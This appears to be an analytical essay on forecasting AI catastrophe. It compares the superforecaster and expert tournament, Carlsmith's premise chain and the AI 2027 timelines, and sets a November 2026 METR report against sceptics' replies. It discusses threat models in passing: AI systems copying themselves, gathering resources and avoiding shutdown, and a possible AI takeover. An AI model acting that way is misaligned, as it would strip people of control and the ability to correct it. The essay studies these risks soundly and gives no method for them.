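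When a predicted catastrophe hasn't happened, "not yet" can be a reasonable answer. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces interviews with Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others about why they are still worried. Hinton's dates are in the future, so he has no failed forecast to explain. The answer becomes less reasonable once the conditions of the prediction are in place. Yudkowsky's warning is about AI far more capable than people, so years without catastrophe before such AI exists are weak evidence against it, while several such years with many of these systems in use would be strong evidence. Some people on his side also agree that they will have raised a false alarm if no AI capable of overpowering humanity has appeared by about 2035.

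Asking forecasters what should happen before the predicted failure is a better test than waiting for it. Someone who expects oversight to fail could predict how many serious incidents monitors will miss next year, or how the share of faults that all AI reviewers miss will change. If those forecasts keep failing, we have a reason to doubt the main prediction long before its date.

False alarms do harm even when the danger is real. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, warns that if people announce human-level AI too early, nobody may listen when it arrives. In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the false alarms gave the villagers good reason to stop trusting the boy but no information about how many wolves there were.

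### The cases side by side

The table shows which of the four premises failed in the main cases from the earlier sections. The cases illustrate the premises and are not a sample of past warnings, so Laplace's rule doesn't apply to them.

| Case | Premise that failed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Malthus on food, 1798 | Growth and supply | Birth rates eventually fell, and harvests grew faster than he thought possible |
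| Crookes on wheat, 1898 | Supply | Farmers ploughed more land, and chemists made fertiliser from air |
| Telephone operators, 1930 | Supply | Machines took over switching |
| Hubbert on American oil, 1956 | Supply, after 48 years | Imports filled the gap until shale drilling |
| Infinite population, 1960 | Growth | Birth rates fell |
| Ehrlich on famine, 1968 | Supply | New wheat and rice raised yields |
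| *The Limits to Growth*, 1972 | Not settled | The growth phase fitted, and the predicted collapse has not come so far |
| Ozone layer, 1974 | Response | Governments banned CFCs |
| Northern cod, 1986 | None | The stock collapsed |
| Internet addresses, early 1990s | Harm | Addresses ran out, and users shared them |
| Half of American electricity for computers, 1999 | Growth | Demand rose far more slowly than the forecast |
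| Intensive care in Lombardy, 2020 | None | Patients went without beds |
| Cost of AI training runs, 2022 | Growth | The trend broke, as the forecasters expected |
| AI training text, 2022 | Supply, and harm so far | Developers used web pages better and found other ways to train |
| Electricity and chips for AI, by 2030 | Not settled | Shortages are delaying some projects |
| Oversight of AI | Response, in part | Companies have paused some training for short periods |

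The premise about supply fails most often in these cases, partly because several of them are famous for that failure. The cases in which no premise failed are all local, as would be expected from the survival effect, because only survivors can compile such a list.

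## How forecasters judge these arguments about AI

People usually estimate the danger from AI numerically in one of three ways. They start from how often comparable events have happened and adjust, give each premise of the argument a probability and multiply, or extend the trends in AI itself. Starting from base rates has mostly produced low estimates, while extending trends has mostly produced alarming ones.

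### The tournament of 2022

Superforecasters, people with an accurate record on many scored questions, tend to start from base rates. The fullest account of their views on AI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate. They made forecasts alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasons.

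The institute paid prizes for accurate short-term forecasts and for persuasive explanations. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, so on the long-range questions it paid people for guessing what other participants would answer. This rewards knowing the group's opinion, whether or not that opinion is right.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
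| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Dividing the bottom row by the top one gives the chance that such a catastrophe would kill everyone, which is 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. These figures are rough because the rows are medians. The two groups therefore disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe, and roughly agreed on how likely one would be to kill everyone.

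Participants with low forecasts argued that killing everyone, including people in remote places, would be extremely hard, that an AI system would need some reason to do it, and that people would notice trouble and switch the system off. Participants with high forecasts replied that older technologies are a poor guide because none could make plans, and that competition would push companies to release systems they didn't understand. Some superforecasters also suspected that the experts were a self-selected group, since people who already fear AI are more likely to study its dangers. About 42% of the experts had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members worry a lot about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The gap between forecasts hardly narrowed over months of discussion, even though participants were offered money for persuading others.

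In 2025 the institute scored the questions whose deadlines had passed. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome of each of four AI tests.

| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
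| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad result was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, but it came in July 2025. The four misses probably share one cause, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would have missed all four. They are closer to one large error, and so are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four independent misses would be.

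Across all the scored questions, which included energy and climate, the two groups were about equally accurate. The people with the best scores were about as worried about extinction as the others. Readers can therefore learn a lot from the check about forecasts of capability, but almost nothing about whether 0.38% or 3% is nearer the truth. Waiting won't help much either. A reader who thinks the two figures equally likely to be right should raise the chance they give the superforecasters' figure only from 50% to 50.7% if humanity survives to 2100.

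The superforecasters probably should have raised their estimate of the risk a little. If their 0.38% assumed only a 50% chance of very capable AI this century, treating such AI as certain would double the figure to 0.76%, which is still a quarter of the experts' median. Most of the gap must come from disagreement about what capable AI would do and how others would respond.

The institute now runs a larger standing panel of experts, which has made the same kind of error as the tournament's forecasters. In 2026 the panel's median forecast for the best 80% time horizon at the end of the year was so low that AI systems had nearly reached it by May.

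### Multiplying the premises

Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI is the best-known attempt to give each premise its own probability. Each probability in the table is conditional on the claims above it being true.

| Claim, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts with advanced skills, at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
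| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised the total to over 10%. Good Judgment, a forecasting company that grew out of Tetlock's research on superforecasters, then asked a group of them to assess the same premises. Their median probability for the conclusion was about 1%.

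Modest differences on each claim can produce a gap this large because the probabilities are multiplied together. A forecaster who gave each of the six claims about three-quarters of Carlsmith's original probability would also end up at 1%. On a single claim, this is the difference between 65% and 49%, which two reasonable people could easily have after reading the same evidence.

The main objection to this method is that multiplying the probabilities of many stages pushes the final estimate down. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His favourite example is a 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to become the Republican candidate. At 50% each, Trump's chance of getting through all six was about 2%, but he won the nomination.

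The error comes from estimating each premise's probability without fully assuming that the earlier premises are true. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world. In one, where AI is hard to control and institutions are weak, each of six premises has a 90% chance of being true. In the other, each has a 30% chance. Averaged over both worlds, each premise has a 60% chance, and multiplying the six averages gives 4.7%. The right answer is the average of 0.9^6 and 0.3^6, which is 27%.

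| Premise | Probability, given that all earlier premises held |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 84% |
| 4 | 88% |
| 5 | 89% |
| 6 | 90% |

Each premise that holds makes it more likely that the world is heading for catastrophe, so the later premises should get higher probabilities. Someone who considers each premise separately will tend to give all six the same probability, such as 60%. In Trump's case, getting through the first two stages would have been strong evidence that Silver was wrong about the party.

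Cautious adjustments also compound. If a forecaster lowers each probability by a tenth of its value to sound moderate, the product falls by almost half with six premises and by about two-thirds with ten. The product also covers only one route to disaster, so an estimate of the total risk has to include other routes.

But forecasters who abandon the chain lose a good protection against being persuaded by detail. People find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less likely, and writing out the steps helps them notice this. A chain could also list everything that has to go right for people to stay in control, and the same habits would then make the danger look too high. Forecasters can check for this by estimating both ways. The two chances should add up to 100%, so if disaster comes out at 5% and safety at 20%, the method has caused the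 75-point shortfall.

### Eight weeks of argument

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether forecasters who multiply the same premises get such different answers because they haven't listened to one another properly. For eight weeks, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters, read the same material, questioned experts and argued.

At the start, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.1%. At the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. By then each side could describe the other's arguments fairly well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

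Expectations about capability don't explain the disagreement either, since both groups gave AI that beats people at most mental work about a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. They were also surprisingly close about the next thousand years, with the sceptics giving a median chance of 30% that AI would do humanity very serious harm and the worried group giving 40%. Much of their disagreement was about speed. The sceptics thought that the world changes slowly and that people would have generations to adapt, so they largely doubted the response premise.

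The institute also looked for questions that could settle the matter before 2030. It asked each person how likely a given answer was and what they would believe if it turned out to be true, then worked out how much closer the groups should expect their views to be. The best question was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would find that AI systems could copy themselves, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

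This is discouraging, though 22 people is a small group and nobody is very good at predicting what would change their mind. If the sceptics really are unworried because they expect slow change, strong evidence of fast change should shift their views more than they predicted in 2023.

### Following the trend

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published the best-known forecast based on trends, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. In one of its two endings, humans go extinct.

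Most of the group expected events to move more slowly than that. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of the authors, describes the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that they saw about an 80% chance that reality would be slower. Kokotajlo's median for the explosion in AI capability had already moved from 2027 to 2028, and some of his co-authors had medians in the early 2030s. They kept 2027 because it was still the year he thought most likely, and because changing it would have been annoying.

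*Checking in on AI-2027*, written by an outsider in the autumn of 2025, found that events were running about one month behind the scenario, but notes that these were the easiest predictions to verify. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario more strictly and found that its numerical measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025. If the whole scenario unfolded at that pace, an event it places in October 2027 would happen in about February 2029.

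Individual results varied widely around the 65% average. The revenue of the leading AI companies was at 80% of the predicted level and has since passed it. The speed-up that AI gives to AI research, which drives everything else in the scenario, was at only 17%. A reader at the start of 2026 could fairly have said that the scenario was right about revenue and test scores but wrong about the feedback loop.

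Kokotajlo's dates have moved in both directions since.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Median of 2028 |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | Median of late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding | Median of mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably during 2027 |

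The AI Futures Project moved its dates later when it adopted a new model. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the new model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one did, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. By spring the trend had reversed, and the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the date more than a year earlier.

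A forecaster who takes new evidence seriously should move their dates in both directions, and one whose dates only ever move later has a worse problem than one whose dates swing. Still, swings of a year or more within months mean that nobody should plan around the median alone.

The models also rest on uncertain assumptions. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say their original method has "huge weaknesses". It estimated when the time horizon METR measures for AI would be long enough for a company to do without human programmers, but nobody knows how long that is, or whether any length would be enough. They came to prefer extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers. Others got later dates from similar inputs. In February 2026, METR published a simpler model by Thomas Kwa, with eight parameters, in which AI does 99% of AI research in about 2032.

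Trend forecasts have also been too slow. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power AI might need to transform the economy, and from that calculated a median date of about 2050. According to a later review by the blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in a comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing. But she had assumed that better algorithms would add 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 65. Her 30% figure came mainly from a study of the image classifier AlexNet.

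### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's report of 5 November found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the current speed-up to AI. The report led forecasters to revise several well-known forecasts within days.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. They define a superhuman AI researcher as AI so good that a company would rather dismiss its human researchers than give up the AI. Lifland's median had been about 2030. The group also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

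They interpreted METR's figures as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then tried several ways of extending the new evidence.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Filter their model for runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
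| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rising research speed-up per point of test score | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because every row relies on data from or about one company, and an error in those data would shift most of the dates together. The February figure seems the weakest. It comes from a model that the new evidence had just cast doubt on, and it uses only runs from the extreme edge of that model's assumptions. Lifland and colleagues looked for what was wrong with the model but say they couldn't reach strong conclusions.

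The results also depend on how quickly the speed-up appeared. In one version, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI was already making research progress 1.2 times as fast as normal in May. The excess over normal speed then grew from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months. If it kept growing by the same factor every six months, research would run nearly ten times as fast as normal by November 2027. If the true figure for May was 1.4, the same calculation gives only about three times. Nobody measured the speed in May well enough to distinguish 1.2 from 1.4.

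Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the report, estimates how much more research labour the speed-up implies. If the pace of progress has doubled while the growth of training compute has not changed, she argues, software progress must be perhaps two to three times as fast. Software progress needs both labour and computing power for experiments. In the simple formula she uses, where both matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so this speed-up would take four to nine times as much labour. Because easy ideas also run out sooner at the higher pace, she raises the estimate to about tenfold.

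Cotra notes that this is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that staff had reported half that speed-up a few months earlier, with an older model. The match is interesting but rather fragile, because many different self-reports would have seemed to fit, depending on the share of research that labour is assumed to account for. If that share were two-thirds instead of half, the starting range would be about three- to fivefold, and if it were a third, 8- to 27-fold.

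Paul Christiano, who helped invent the main method of training chatbots on human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave the most pessimistic forecast. In a series of lectures, he said that the risk of an AI takeover within three years is high, and roughly 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. In 2023 he had put the chance of a takeover at 22%, without giving a date. He thinks realistic policies would bring the risk below 50% but still leave it exceptionally high.

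His reasons go beyond the growth premise. BetaKit (2026) reports that he expects people to soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and to have to rely on AI to check AI. He also thinks AI brought more advances in mathematics in October than in the previous decade, and asks what would happen if machine learning sped up in the same way. Christiano says his own number, like any other, is a subjective opinion, because there is no reference class or quantitative model to base it on.

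Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, hardly changed his mind. He asks why people needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months, and points out that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, and he worries that others are now treating a possibility as the expected outcome.

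These forecasters' judgments are not independent. Mother Jones describes a small community where many people know one another well (Cotra and Christiano are married). It reports that even there, most people still expect the gravest risks to be years rather than months away.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes fast progress towards an AI researcher from progress that keeps accelerating afterwards. He breaks the feedback loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more effective research, and more research produces better AI. He thinks METR's evidence makes the first link look much stronger than he had believed, but the other two only slightly stronger, since a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold research back.

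Whether there is an explosion depends on the product of the three links. In an invented example, a 1% improvement in AI adds 3% to research labour, half of this turns into extra research, and each 1% of extra research improves AI by 0.6%. The first 1% then leads to another 0.9%, which leads to 0.81%, and so on, for a total of 10%. If the first link is 4% instead of 3%, each round is 1.2 times the one before and the total grows without limit. A moderate error in estimating one link can therefore change whether a forecaster predicts an explosion. Davidson says it could go either way and that he is less bullish than the AI Futures Project.

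### The sceptics' answers

The most detailed reply, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on the work that AI companies give their own systems. It finds that AI can reach 80% success only on real research tasks that would take a human up to about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in AI's favour for unclear or impossible tasks. Estimates from test scores and METR's trend are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

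If the time horizon doubles every four months, a 33-fold gap between tests and real work amounts to a delay of only about 20 months. The essay's stronger point is that OpenAI's real-work horizon also grew much more slowly than the trend between June and October. If real-work horizons do grow more slowly, the gap will keep widening and dates forecast from the tests will be of little use. But four months is a short period, and staff who trust AI more may give it harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement.

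The essay also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but both could be right, because the spending could also have gone to more researchers and more computing power for experiments.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, had made a more general argument in September. He lists six things that people confuse: delegating tasks to AI, automating tasks, automating a whole process, faster progress, AI that improves itself, and an intelligence explosion. None of these guarantees the next. He says AI already writes nearly all the code in many software teams, yet those teams release software only moderately faster and still need people. He expects the same in research, where people would still do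 the work that nobody can write down as a task.

METR's report appeared after he wrote this and is evidence against one part of it, because the report measures models' progress, not the amount of code. It provides much less evidence about the last two items on his list. Narayanan also values the human bottleneck because it keeps people in control, and he thinks regulators should concentrate on research loops that run without people.

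Other critics distrust the source. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that METR has close ties to the industry, that Anthropic removed the most useful evidence, and that Anthropic was about to sell shares and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Investors might pay more for a company whose AI speeds up its own research. However, METR takes no money from AI companies, and a warning about loss of control would be an unusual way to attract investors. The missing evidence is the more serious complaint, and Cotra herself asks for much more to be made public.

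Part of this dispute will have an answer soon. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 was wrong if, at the start of 2028, every AI company still needs human researchers and none has deliberately slowed down. If companies do slow down, the forecast no longer applies, because it assumed that they wouldn't. Christiano's estimate of even odds is much harder to check, because it assumes that companies build AI in the fastest and easiest way, which he is campaigning to prevent.
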